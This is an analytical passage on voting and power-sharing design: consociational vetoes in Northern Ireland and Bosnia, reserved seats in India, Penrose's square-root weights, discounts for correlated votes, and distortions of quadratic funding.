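Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. Certain decisions, including the budget, need *cross-community support*. Under UK law, this means either a majority of the members voting, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of each of these two groups.

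Members who designate as neither unionist nor nationalist count towards the overall total but not towards either group's total. After the 2022 election, the Assembly had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. Suppose all 90 members vote on a measure that most of them support.

| Votes in favour | Unionists (37) | Nationalists (35) | Others (18) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 14 | 35 | 18 | 67 | Fails |
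| One unionist and one other trade votes | 15 | 35 | 17 | 67 | Passes |

In the first version, 74% of the Assembly but only 38% of unionists support the measure. The trade raises unionist support to just over 40% without changing the total. If everyone votes, 23 unionists or 22 nationalists can block a measure by themselves, but the 18 members who are neither unionist nor nationalist cannot, even if they all vote together.

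This difference mattered in November 2001, when David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, stood for re-election as First Minister. At the time, the post required a majority among both unionists and nationalists. Every nationalist who voted and more than 70% of the Assembly supported him, but he lost among unionists by 29 to 30. Four days later, he won the unionist vote by 31 to 29 after three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither side, redesignated themselves as unionists. Their votes could decide the result only once they were counted in one of the two groups.

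Parties have also used the veto on matters well outside disputes between the two communities. Thirty members can sign a "petition of concern" to require cross-community support for almost any vote. In 2015 a motion for same-sex marriage won a majority, 53 votes to 52, but failed because the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had used a petition to require cross-community support. Since a 2022 reform, the signatories must come from at least two parties.

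### Reserved offices in Bosnia and Herzegovina

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina is part of the 1995 Dayton Agreement, which ended a war of nearly four years. It distinguishes three "constituent peoples" (Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs) from "Others", such as Roma, Jews and people who decline to identify with any of the three. The country has two main parts, called Entities: the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where most Bosniaks and Croats live, and the mostly Serb Republika Srpska. The three-member Presidency consists of a Bosniak and a Croat from the Federation and a Serb from Republika Srpska. The same territorial restrictions apply to the upper house of parliament, the House of Peoples, which has five members from each people.

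Others cannot hold any of these offices. Based on the 2013 census figures that the European Court of Human Rights gives in *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), this excludes about 130,000 people. The territorial restrictions also exclude Serbs in the Federation and Bosniaks and Croats in Republika Srpska, roughly another 257,000 people. Together, the excluded groups make up about 11% of the population.

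Each people also has a veto in the House of Peoples. If three of its five delegates declare that a proposal would destroy one of their people's vital interests, the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass. Another people's delegates can object to the declaration, which leads to conciliation and, if that fails, a review by the Constitutional Court. Two-thirds of the members from either Entity can also block a decision in either house.

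The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined the system in a 2005 opinion quoted by the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). It accepted that ethnic groups emerging from war did not trust one another enough for simple majority rule. But it thought the main problem with the vital interest veto was its "preventive effect", because politicians would not hold a vote if they expected a veto. Politicians had rarely used the veto, but a count of recorded vetoes leaves out proposals that nobody brought forward. The Commission also thought the veto strengthened whichever delegation was least willing to compromise, and recommended limiting it mainly to matters such as language, education and culture.

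A people's delegates can also block legislation without a formal veto. The House of Peoples can meet only if a majority of each people's delegates attend, so three absent delegates from one people can prevent a session. OHR (2026), a report from the office of the international High Representative who oversees the peace agreement, describes politicians using this quorum rule as a "blockage mechanism". Every law the lower house had recently passed was waiting for the upper house, including laws Bosnia needed before it could start EU membership talks.

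In *Sejdić and Finci* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the exclusion of Others from the Presidency and the House of Peoples. Neither Dervo Sejdić nor Jakob Finci could stand for these bodies, because Sejdić is Roma and Finci is Jewish. The Court acknowledged that the original aim was to restore peace, but found no objective and reasonable justification for keeping the two men out. It reasoned that power-sharing does not have to exclude everyone outside the main groups. Later judgments applied the same principle to Azra Zornić, who declined to declare an ethnicity, and Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska.

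Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser in Sarajevo, then challenged the rules as a voter rather than as a candidate, because they kept him from voting for the people he preferred. A panel of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by six to one in 2023. According to a summary on Lexploria, a legal database, the judges thought an upper house for the three peoples alone might have been acceptable if its powers had been narrow. But in June 2025 the Court's Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible. It found that Kovačević had abused the application process, partly through offensive remarks about the Court's president, and that he was not a victim in the legal sense. According to the Court's *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), he sought a general change to the constitution rather than to vindicate his own rights.

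The Grand Chamber did not approve the ethnic rules, and excluded candidates have continued to win cases. Zlatan Begić, a member of the lower house who declares no affiliation with any of the three peoples, won two in February 2026, and the judgments became final in May. One concerned the posts of chair and deputy chair of his own chamber. The other, *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)*, concerned the presidency and vice-presidencies of the Federation. Bosnia's Constitutional Court had already ruled in his favour on those offices in January 2025.

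Yet the October 2026 general election was the fifth since *Sejdić and Finci*, and the offices were still closed to Others. The mediators at Dayton had accepted the ethnic provisions reluctantly. To allow for their removal, they inserted a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law. The Constitutional Court has since held that the Convention does not take priority over the constitution itself. Only parliament can amend the constitution, and the parties that benefit from the current rules can veto amendments there, which makes the rules hard to remove.

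Reserving an office for a group also does not settle who should elect its holder. Residents of the Federation elect both the Bosniak and the Croat members of the Presidency, so Bosniak voters can decide who holds the Croat seat (Euronews, 2023). Kovačević ran for that seat in 2026. A former leader of the Croat party that had tried to block his candidacy urged Bosniaks not to choose the Croats' representative for them (Federalna, *Reakcije na presudu Suda BiH u slučaju kandidature Slavena Kovačevića*, 2026). Darijana Filipović, from the largest Croat party, won by 108,384 votes to 71,258 in the count reported by Vecernji.ba (*Slaven Kovačević nakon debakla na izborima*). Letting only Croats elect the Croat member would remove the complaint, but it would require an official record of every voter's ethnicity.

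### Reserved seats in India

India reserves seats in its state legislatures for two disadvantaged groups, the Scheduled Castes, whom higher castes once treated as untouchable, and the Scheduled Tribes. Only members of the relevant group can stand for a reserved seat, but all voters in the constituency can vote. B. R. Ambedkar, the most prominent leader of the untouchable castes, had wanted separate electorates. He accepted shared electorates in 1932, after Mohandas Gandhi began a fast against separate ones. The legislators who win these seats have no veto, so the system is a test of what a group can achieve just by having members in the legislature.

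The economist Rohini Pande ran this test in *Can Mandated Political Representation Provide Disadvantaged Minorities Policy Influence?* (2003). States that reserve many seats also tend to have large disadvantaged populations, which might affect policy anyway. Pande separated the two influences by using a delay in the rules. Each category's share of reserved seats follows its share of the population in the census, but changes only when officials revise the seats. Until then, two states with similar populations can have different numbers of reserved seats.

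Using data from 16 states between 1960 and 1992, Pande found that an extra percentage point of seats for the Scheduled Castes raised their quota of government jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. More seats for the Scheduled Tribes led to more spending on welfare programmes for them. Seats in the legislature thus helped these groups obtain a kind of benefit that a veto cannot secure, since, as Briffault points out, a veto can stop a hostile law but cannot pass a budget.

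However, more targeted spending does not guarantee better lives. Aimee Chin and Nishith Prakash (2011) used a similar design and found that seats for the Scheduled Tribes reduced poverty, while seats for the Scheduled Castes had no detectable effect on it. In *Development from Representation?*, Francesca Jensenius (2015) used data from more than 3,000 constituencies in 15 states to compare similar reserved and unreserved constituencies. She found no detectable difference in overall development or in the position of the Scheduled Castes after three decades. This does not contradict Pande, because job quotas apply to a whole state and a comparison between constituencies within a state would miss their benefits. But it does count against the hope that a representative from a disadvantaged group will transform the district that elects them.

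### Power-sharing and peace across countries

It is harder to test whether group vetoes prevent violence, because countries often adopt them after a war or when they fear one. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Scott Gates, Benjamin Graham and colleagues, 2016) used global data from 1975 to 2010 and separated three kinds of institution. *Inclusive* institutions, such as mutual vetoes and reserved positions, guarantee groups a part in central government. *Dispersive* ones give power to regions. *Constraining* ones, such as independent courts and protection for religious freedom, limit what any government can do to people. Constraining institutions were most clearly associated with peace, while the evidence for the other two was much weaker.

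Joel Selway and Kharis Templeman (2012) were more sceptical. *The Myth of Consociationalism?* examined 106 political regimes in 101 countries and found little support for the claim that proportional representation, parliamentary government and federalism reduce political violence in ethnically diverse countries. Their measures cover only part of what Lijphart recommended and do not include group vetoes. Comparisons of this kind also cannot show what would have happened in Bosnia or Northern Ireland without power-sharing. Still, the finding about constraining institutions suggests that rights that apply to everyone may protect minorities better than a guaranteed share of power.

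### Do group rights deepen divisions?

The American political scientist Donald Horowitz argues that fixed group rights reward the leaders who do most to deepen divisions. *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) explains that once most people vote for ethnic parties, each party competes mainly with rivals from its own group. If a leader compromises with another group, a rival can call it betrayal and win votes that the leader cannot replace with votes from outsiders. Guaranteed offices make this worse because leaders can get them without support from other groups. Horowitz prefers rules that make politicians seek votes across ethnic lines. Under Nigeria's 1979 constitution, for example, a winning presidential candidate needed at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states.

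Lijphart replied that in deeply divided countries, strong group loyalties exist before the constitution recognises them, and that ignoring them leaves minorities under the control of the largest group. He also doubted that minorities would accept a moderate politician from the majority in place of their own representatives. He conceded more about the danger of freezing divisions. In a 1995 essay, he preferred *self-determined* groups, which form when people choose to organise together, to *predetermined* groups, which a constitution names. Proportional representation, for instance, lets any sufficiently large group win seats without an official list, and Dutch law funds schools for any community that can attract enough pupils. Later writers have proposed more flexible forms of power-sharing along similar lines.

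The record of countries with named groups fits Horowitz's prediction only in part. RFE/RL's *Nationalist Parties, Dodik Dominate Bosnian Election Amid Low Turnout* describes victories for nationalist forces in Bosnia's 2026 election, and Jerković (2026), in *Bosna i Hercegovina nakon izbora*, puts turnout at 42%, the lowest on record. But a country might well have nationalist parties after an ethnic war under any constitution. In Northern Ireland, the harder-line DUP and Sinn Féin had both overtaken their more moderate rivals by the Assembly election of November 2003, five and a half years after the 1998 peace agreement, much as Horowitz would expect. But the number of members who designate as neither unionist nor nationalist grew from 8 of 108 in 1998 to 18 of 90 in 2022. Official categories did not stop voters from moving away from them, although the rules still give these members less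 power to block a decision.

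## Square-root weights and correlated votes

When delegates cast blocks of votes on behalf of whole populations, the voting rule must set the size of each block. In the town with three groups, votes in proportion to population would give A 60 votes out of 100 and leave B and C with no influence. One vote per group would give a group of ten people the same weight as a group of sixty. Lionel Penrose's square-root rule falls between these two. He derived it from the requirement that every citizen have the same chance of deciding the outcome.

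### Penrose's derivation

Penrose defined voting power as the probability that one person's vote changes the outcome when everyone else votes at random, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) explains. A citizen with a delegate on a council changes the outcome only if their vote settles their own group's position and the group's block of votes then settles the council's decision. Their power is the product of the two probabilities. The square-root rule follows in four steps:

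1. A vote settles a group's position when the other members split evenly. If K other members (an even number) each vote yes or no with equal probability, there are 2ᴷ possible patterns of votes, and K!/[(K/2)!]² of them are ties. With four other members, six of the 16 patterns are ties, so the chance is 37.5%.
2. For large K, Stirling's approximation for factorials reduces this chance to √(2/(πK)). It is about 8% with 100 other members and 0.08% with a million. Multiplying the membership by 100 therefore divides each member's chance by only 10.
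3. To give all citizens equal power, a group's chance of settling the council's decision must grow with the square root of its membership, which cancels the fall in step 2.
4. If a group's power on the council roughly matches its share of the votes, each group should get votes in proportion to the square root of its size.

In Penrose's example of the square-root rule, a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million.

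In the town, the weights are 7.75 for A, 5.48 for B and 3.16 for C. They add up to 16.39, so a majority needs more than 8.19. A can no longer decide alone, and any two groups can outvote the third.

| Group | Chance that a member settles the group's vote | Member's power with weights 60, 30 and 10 | Member's power with square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 14% | 0% | 7% |
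| C | 25% | 0% | 12% |

The result is less lopsided than before but still unequal, because step 4 fails with only three groups. Any two groups can win, so all three have the same power on the council despite their different weights. Penrose believed that power comes to match weight as the number of voters on a council grows, and Lindner and Machover proved this for some special cases in *L.S. Penrose's limit theorem* (2004). On a small council, power and weight can differ widely. From 1958 to 1972, the six members of the European Economic Community had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg, with 1 vote, had no power because the other members all had even numbers of votes and so could never reach a total of 11, the only total at which its vote would have changed the outcome.

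### The Jagiellonian compromise

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed a version of Penrose's rule for the EU Council in *Voting in the European Union*. Each state's weight would be proportional to the square root of its population, and a decision would need 62% of the total weight to pass. They chose 62% because, with 25 member states, each state's voting power then almost exactly matched its weight. Germany, for example, had 10.37% of the weight and 10.36% of the voting power. Polish journalists named the proposal the Jagiellonian compromise.

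The square-root proposal was a compromise between two other rules. The Treaty of Nice, then in force, gave Poland nearly as much voting power as Germany (8.1% against 8.6%), although Germany had more than twice as many people. The draft European Constitution, which counted states and populations, would have given Poland 6.7% and Germany 13.4%. Square-root weights would have given them 7.1% and 10.4%.

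Poland's government proposed square-root weights in the treaty negotiations of 2007. Its negotiator Ośniecka-Tamecka writes in *Process of Negotiation about Voting System in the Council* that a decision would have needed a majority of member states and about 62% of the square-root weights. The Polish slogan was "The square root or death", according to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008). At a summit in June, Poland accepted the rule based on states and populations in return for a delay until 2014 and a further three-year transition, as DW's *Compromise* (2007) reported. In the meantime, Poland kept the Nice rules, which gave it 27 votes to Germany's 29. This was a better ratio than the 65 to 96 in its own proposal, so the proposal's defeat did not disadvantage Poland for several years. The Council still uses the rule based on states and populations.

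### Real voters swing together

Penrose's derivation assumes that citizens vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. In a country of ten million such voters, the typical gap between yes and no would be about 2,500 votes, or 0.025% of the total, and real national votes are rarely that close.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that votes are independent, using state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If it held, percentage margins would shrink in proportion to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters in a state. The best fit was n^−0.16, so large states had only slightly closer results than small ones. US legislative elections and European national elections also fitted the square-root law poorly.

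The reason is that a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction. To confirm this, Gelman and his colleagues took presidential results by congressional district, removed the national swing, and shuffled the districts at random into artificial states. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's model predicts. The square-root law is therefore mathematically sound for voters who don't share local, regional or national influences, but such voters are rare.

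In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch looks for the weights that bring the council's result as close as possible to the popular vote when votes can be correlated within a state but are independent between states. The best weight for a state is proportional to its expected margin, which is the number of people on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. This is the net number of people the delegate speaks for. If voters are independent, the expected margin grows with √n and averages about six people in group A. But if shared beliefs typically split every group 60–40, the margins are 12 in A, 6 in B and 2 in C, and the weights should be proportional to population.

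Gelman and his colleagues' data suggest weights close to n^0.9, though they consider proportional weights simpler and nearly as fair. In the town, an exponent of 0.9 gives A about 40 votes, B 21 and C 8, so A again decides alone. Correcting Penrose's assumption removes most of the protection his rule seemed to offer small groups.

Defenders of the square root, such as the economist Dennis Leech, reply that a constitution should be designed without regard to how people happen to vote, giving every possible combination of votes equal weight. Gelman and colleagues answer convincingly that a model can treat all voters alike and still allow neighbours to vote together, and that a rule meant for general use should fit the patterns found in nearly every election. Despite its title, the experiment in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* doesn't undermine this answer. It found that in supervised chat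 rooms two standard indices reflected the power of blocks of votes, while simple proportionality did not, but this concerns a block's power on a council, and the dispute is about a citizen's power over the block.

Kirsch still prefers the square root for constitutions, because correlations can change within a few years and because he thinks protecting small countries from large ones matters more than the reverse. The second reason may be good, but it is a reason to favour small groups and is unrelated to equal power for citizens.

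### Correlated votes as evidence

Correlation among members' votes increases the weight a group should have when the aim is to represent its members, but usually reduces it when the votes are evidence about which option is correct.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) sets out the basic result, the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. If p is 0.6, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

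This improvement comes from errors cancelling out, which happens less when voters make the same mistakes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as causes of correlation. Some of these also make voters better informed, so it may be impossible to fully satisfy both of the theorem's premises, that voters are independent and that they are competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in a working paper, *Jury Theorems* (2016), that the two premises are in fundamental tension.

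A standard formula converts correlated voters into an *effective number* of independent ones. If the average correlation between two voters' errors is r, the variance of the share of correct votes is p(1−p)[1+(n−1)r]/n. For independent voters, it is p(1−p)/n. The number of independent voters that would produce the same variance as n correlated ones is therefore

n/(1+(n−1)r).

As n grows, this approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.1 no group can count as more than ten people. The table shows the three groups at this correlation, with p at 0.6, and uses an approximation for majority accuracy from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

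| Members | Effective number | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.7 | 94% | 73% |
| 30 | 7.7 | 87% | 71% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 74% | 68% |

A has six times as many members as C but is only about five percentage points more accurate. A rule could therefore scale down each approval so that a unanimous group contributes its effective number. In the original contest, X would score 8.7 and Y 11.8. If all of A backed one proposal and all of B and C backed another, B and C would win by 13.0 to 8.7. A won that contest under the rule that halved only the approvals after a group's twentieth.

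These effective numbers resemble Penrose's square-root weights but rest on the opposite assumption. Penrose's weights are right for a delegate whose group members vote independently, whereas a group's effective number falls below its headcount only if its members do not vote independently.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models judging written statements and answers was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Better ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from an unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on others. Discounting correlated votes can keep people from trusting a unanimous panel too much, but it can't supply the missing independent judgements.

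The formula also leaves out how the correlation arises, which can matter more than its size. Suppose all 60 members of A copy one person, who is right 60% of the time, in 10% of votes and judge independently in the rest. The correlation is 0.1, and the majority is right about 91% of the time. Suppose instead that in every vote each member has a 32% chance of copying an opinion leader who is also right 60% of the time. The correlation is again 0.1, but the majority is right only about 63% of the time, because when the leader is wrong, the majority usually is too. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses the first kind of model to show that the effective number does not determine the benefit of majority voting. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in very large groups, the majority is wrong exactly as often as shared influences push each voter's chance of being right below one half.

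*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports Krishna Ladha's 1992 result that negative correlation across groups can make majorities more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed. If two groups tend to err in opposite directions, their mistakes partly cancel, which is one of the better arguments for valuing agreement between rivals.

### Why people agree

A correlation discount needs some estimate of r, and the easiest thing to measure is how often people vote alike. But they may do so for three different reasons:

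- **Shared error:** they rely on the same faulty source, or the same person misled them.
- **Shared interest:** the decision would affect each of them in the same way.
- **Independent agreement:** each examined the question separately and reached the same conclusion.

Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, argues that the purpose of a ballot is at least sometimes to identify the policy that best serves everyone. When people vote for that purpose, shared errors are a real concern, and discounting correlated votes improves accuracy because the votes contain less evidence than their number suggests. But when people vote on their own stakes, a discount undercounts those stakes. The jury theorem may not apply to these votes at all, because they record what people stand to lose, not which option they think is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence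 of an objectively correct option the theorem's main metaphysical assumption.

Competent people often agree because they are each right, and this agreement is easily mistaken for shared error. A discount based on observed agreement therefore gives independent experts less weight the more accurate they are. Suppose 60 experts each have a 90% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. If their errors are independent, the correct value of r is zero and they should count as 60. But any two of them give the same answer 82% of the time, and the correlation between their answers is 0.64. With that value of r, the formula counts them as only 1.5. If each had a 60% chance of being right, the correlation would be 0.04 and they would count as about 18.

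To avoid this mistake, we need to know what caused the votes. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* separates common causes that are related to the truth from those that are not. A clear photograph of a crime scene and the heat in the courtroom may both influence every juror, but only the photograph is a reason to believe the verdict.

### A village and a polluting plant

Suppose a district of 100 people votes on whether to allow a new industrial plant. Sixty live in a village downwind of the site, and all of them have asthma and vote against the plant. The other 40 live scattered across the district, belong to no common group, and vote for the plant because they want the jobs. On a simple count, the district rejects the plant by 60 to 40. If the rule treats the village as a group with r = 0.1, the villagers' 60 votes count as 8.7, and the district approves the plant by 40 to 8.7.

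Whether this is an improvement depends on why the villagers agree. Perhaps they all read the same leaflet, which wrongly warned of toxic fumes when the plant would emit only steam. Their 60 votes then contain little more evidence than the leaflet alone, and the discount leads to the better decision.

Or perhaps everyone knows that the fumes would cause asthma attacks. The villagers vote alike because each would fall ill, and 60 people having attacks is 60 times as bad as one person having them, however similar their reasons for objecting. Even if an attack were no worse than losing a job opportunity, the discount would lead to the approval of a plant that takes away 60 units of welfare and provides 40.

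In a third version, nobody knows whether the fumes are harmful. The owner runs the plant for a trial month, and each villager keeps a private record of symptoms and concludes that the fumes make breathing harder. Sixty separate records are strong evidence, and people with asthma are better placed than their neighbours to notice the effect. Counting them as 8.7 discards most of the evidence from the trial. Some discount might still be right, because a high pollen count that month could have affected all 60 records. Dietrich and List make a similar point about courtrooms in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors usually depend on one shared body of evidence, so additional jurors may interpret it better but cannot correct it if it is misleading.

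The ballots and group memberships are identical in all three versions, so a formula that uses only this information cannot distinguish the versions. The district could ask residents separately whether the fumes are harmful and whether they want the plant, and apply a discount only to the first question. But the villagers would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and people who want jobs would have a reason to deny it.

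## Quadratic funding and why social ties distort it

Quadratic voting and quadratic funding discourage people from exaggerating what they have at stake by making strong support expensive. The main arguments for them depend on each participant acting alone.

In *quadratic voting* (QV), casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so the marginal cost of a vote is about 2v credits. Suppose a voter would gain u if her side won, and thinks each extra vote raises its chance of winning by p. She buys votes until 2v equals pu, so she casts pu/2 votes. If p is the same for everyone, people vote in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake in total wins. For example, if 60 people would each gain 1 from a measure and 40 would each lose 2, each opponent buys twice as many votes as each supporter, and the measure fails with 80 votes against for every 60 in favour.

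Lalley and Weyl showed in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2018) that p varies between voters. In a lopsided contest, a single voter on the losing side with an extreme stake may buy enough votes to reverse the result. But the chance that such a voter exists shrinks as the electorate grows, and the expected loss of welfare approaches zero. Voters in this model pay with money. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalised the version with equal credit budgets, in which wealth cannot buy influence. They consider collusion the most worrying weakness of both versions. One person spends 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each spend only 10 credits in total.

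### From votes to donations

QV needs a list of questions to vote on, and a philanthropist who wants to support free software may not know which projects belong on it. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed *quadratic funding* (QF) for this situation. Anyone can suggest a project, and a subsidy tops up the donations it attracts.

A *public good* is something that people can benefit from without paying, such as free software or street lighting. Donations alone usually provide too little of it, because each donor considers only their own benefit and hopes that others will pay, which is called *free-riding*. Suppose two neighbours share an unlit path, and spending F dollars on lighting gives each of them a benefit worth 50 ln F dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more dollar is worth 50/F to each neighbour and 100/F to both together.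 They should keep spending until the last dollar is worth one dollar to the two of them, which happens at F = 100. But a selfish neighbour stops giving once the last dollar is worth a dollar to her alone, so total donations stop at 50. A majority vote on the budget does not generally solve this either, because it follows the median voter, while the best budget depends on the average benefit.

If donors give c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, QF funds the project at

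F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Ten people who give $1 each produce $100 of funding, $90 of it subsidy, while one person who gives $10 produces $10 and no subsidy. Multiplying out the square shows that every pair of donors adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to the subsidy. The ten donors form 45 pairs that add $2 each, and a single donor forms no pairs.

To see how QF corrects free-riding, let S be the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². A donor who gives slightly more raises F by S/√cᵢ for each extra dollar. Write Vᵢ′(F) for the value to donor i of one more dollar of funding. A selfish donor keeps giving until the benefit of the last dollar equals its cost:

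Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S.

The right-hand side is the donor's share of the summed square roots. These shares add up to 1, so the donors' values for one more dollar of funding also add up to 1, which is the condition for the best funding level. In the example, each neighbour accounts for half of S, so 50/F = 1/2 and F = 100. Each gives $25, and the subsidy adds $50.

The derivation assumes that benefits rise smoothly with diminishing returns, that donors ignore who pays for the subsidy, and that they don't care about one another.

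### Donors who care about one another

In a model of *prosocial utility*, which goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, people act on their own benefit plus a weighted sum of other people's. Let αᵢⱼ be the weight that person i gives to person j's benefit. Person i then donates as if their benefit were

Uᵢ(F) = Vᵢ(F) + Σ αᵢⱼVⱼ(F),

where the sum covers everyone except i. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller and colleagues prove that QF overshoots the best funding level when people have ties of this kind. Donor i now gives until Uᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S. The shares still add up to 1, so the Uᵢ′(F) do too. Subtracting the sympathetic terms leaves

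Σ Vᵢ′(F) = 1 − Σ αᵢⱼVⱼ′(F).

If at least one person gives weight to someone else who would benefit from more funding, the right-hand side is below 1. The last dollar is then worth less than a dollar to the people who benefit from it. Because returns diminish, this means that funding has passed the best level. (The published proof uses Vⱼ at one point where it needs Vⱼ′, but the theorem is correct.)

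If each neighbour values the other's benefit as much as her own, each acts as if lighting were worth 100 ln F to her. The condition becomes 100/F = 1/2, so QF funds the lighting at $200, twice the best level. The table compares this with plain donations. Net benefit is what the lighting is worth to both neighbours minus its total cost, which includes any subsidy.

| Method | Neighbours | Funding | Net benefit |
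|---|---|---|---|
| Plain donations | Selfish | $50 | $341 |
| Plain donations | Fully count each other's benefit | $100 | $361 |
| QF | Selfish | $100 | $361 |
| QF | Fully count each other's benefit | $200 | $330 |

The devoted neighbours would have reached the best level without any subsidy. With QF, they do worse than selfish neighbours who get no subsidy. Buterin and colleagues recognised a version of this problem and called it "a bit of a paradox". QF is meant to help communities direct their own projects, but it relies on people not having strong community ties outside the system.

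The theorem depends on what counts as welfare. Miller and colleagues include only each person's own benefit, to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If the pleasure that each neighbour takes in the other's benefit also counted, the total would be 200 ln F, and $200 would be the best level. But then a project would deserve more public money just because its users have more friends. That is hard to accept as a rule for spending a subsidy, so the narrower measure seems right here.

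### What a group gains by acting together

The square root limits how much more subsidy one donor can attract by giving more, but not how much a group can attract when all its members give more. The ten people who give $1 each attract a subsidy of $90. If one of them gives $4 instead, the subsidy rises to $108. The part that depends on that donor only doubles, from $18 to $36, although the donation quadruples. If all ten give $4, the subsidy quadruples to $360. In general, when n people give equal amounts that add up to T, the subsidy is (n − 1)T, which is proportional to T.

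Buterin and colleagues expected selfish people to have trouble exploiting this. In one of their examples, a hundred people each give $1,000 to a project that will share its funding among them, and the system pays a tenth of what the QF formula prescribes. The project gets $1 million, or $10,000 per member. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and still receives $9,801, ending up $801 better off. Every member has the same incentive, so the scheme is likely to collapse.

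But this protection works only against selfish members. A person who defects saves $1,000, but the group loses $19,900 in funding. A member who cares about the others would keep giving, so social ties can keep the group together even when each member would gain by defecting.

### When the subsidy is limited

No funder can promise an unlimited subsidy. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026) describes the method as a way to distribute a shared matching pool. The platform's pools have usually held between $50,000 and $200,000. Gitcoin calculates each project's subsidy with the QF formula, then multiplies all the subsidies by the same factor so that they add up to the pool. Each project also keeps its direct donations.

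When the pool is fixed, any excess subsidy for one project comes out of the others' share. Suppose two projects each have ten donors who give $1, and the pool is $90. Each project gets $45. If the second project's donors are friends who agree to give $4 each, its calculated subsidy rises from $90 to $360, while the first project's stays at $90. The second project now gets $72 from the pool and the first gets $18, although the first is as useful and as popular as before. Gitcoin's round managers complained that QF had become a popularity contest because of effects like this.

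Miller and colleagues give a more extreme case. Two people benefit from one project and a third person benefits from another. Everyone else benefits from neither but donates to the second project for the third person's sake. As the number of these friends grows, the second project ends up with the entire pool.

A fixed pool removes the guarantee of optimal funding even if all donors are selfish. Let k be the factor that scales down the subsidies, and suppose donors take it as given. If a project has n equal donors, they stop giving when another dollar of funding is worth a combined n/(kn + 1 − k) dollars to them. If k is 0.1, this is about $5.30 with ten donors and $9.20 with a hundred. Both projects therefore get too little, and moving subsidy from the smaller project to the larger one would do more good. Buterin and colleagues argue that a limited subsidy is still spread almost optimally,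 because this value approaches 1/k for every project with many donors. That is a fair defence only for projects with many donors.

Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, proposes a different rule, which divides a limited pool in proportion to each project's full QF amount and keeps the donations for a later round. Donors therefore pay only to change how the pool is divided. Pasquini concludes that, if everyone knows everyone's preferences, one more dollar becomes equally valuable in every project.

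The proof has a gap because it adds up conditions that hold only if everyone donates to every project. Nobody would do that, since raising every project's amount in proportion costs the donor money without changing how the pool is divided. Suppose a $100 pool is divided between two projects, and each person benefits from only one of them. Funding of F dollars is worth 400 ln F in total to the first project's supporters and 100 ln F to the second's. The best division is $80 and $20, but Pasquini's own condition for each donor leads to about $67 and $33.

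Donors may also not know how much others value a project. Buterin and colleagues assumed that they do, but thought this assumption mattered little. However, in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (2022; published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2025), Freitas and Maldonado found that when people are unsure of one another's preferences, QF is fully efficient only in special cases. One is when everyone's benefit grows with the square root of funding, because each person's best donation then doesn't depend on what others give.

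The size of the loss depends on how quickly returns diminish. Freitas and Maldonado simulated populations of up to 200 in which each person was equally likely to value the project at a low amount or at twice that amount. With logarithmic benefits, QF's advantage over a planner who knew only these odds disappeared as the population grew, but the total loss levelled off, so the loss per person became tiny. When returns diminished faster, QF's loss reached nearly four times the planner's. The comparison is demanding because a real funder may not know the odds. Strong ties can do much more damage. They doubled the spending of two neighbours who knew each other's preferences perfectly.

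### One person posing as many

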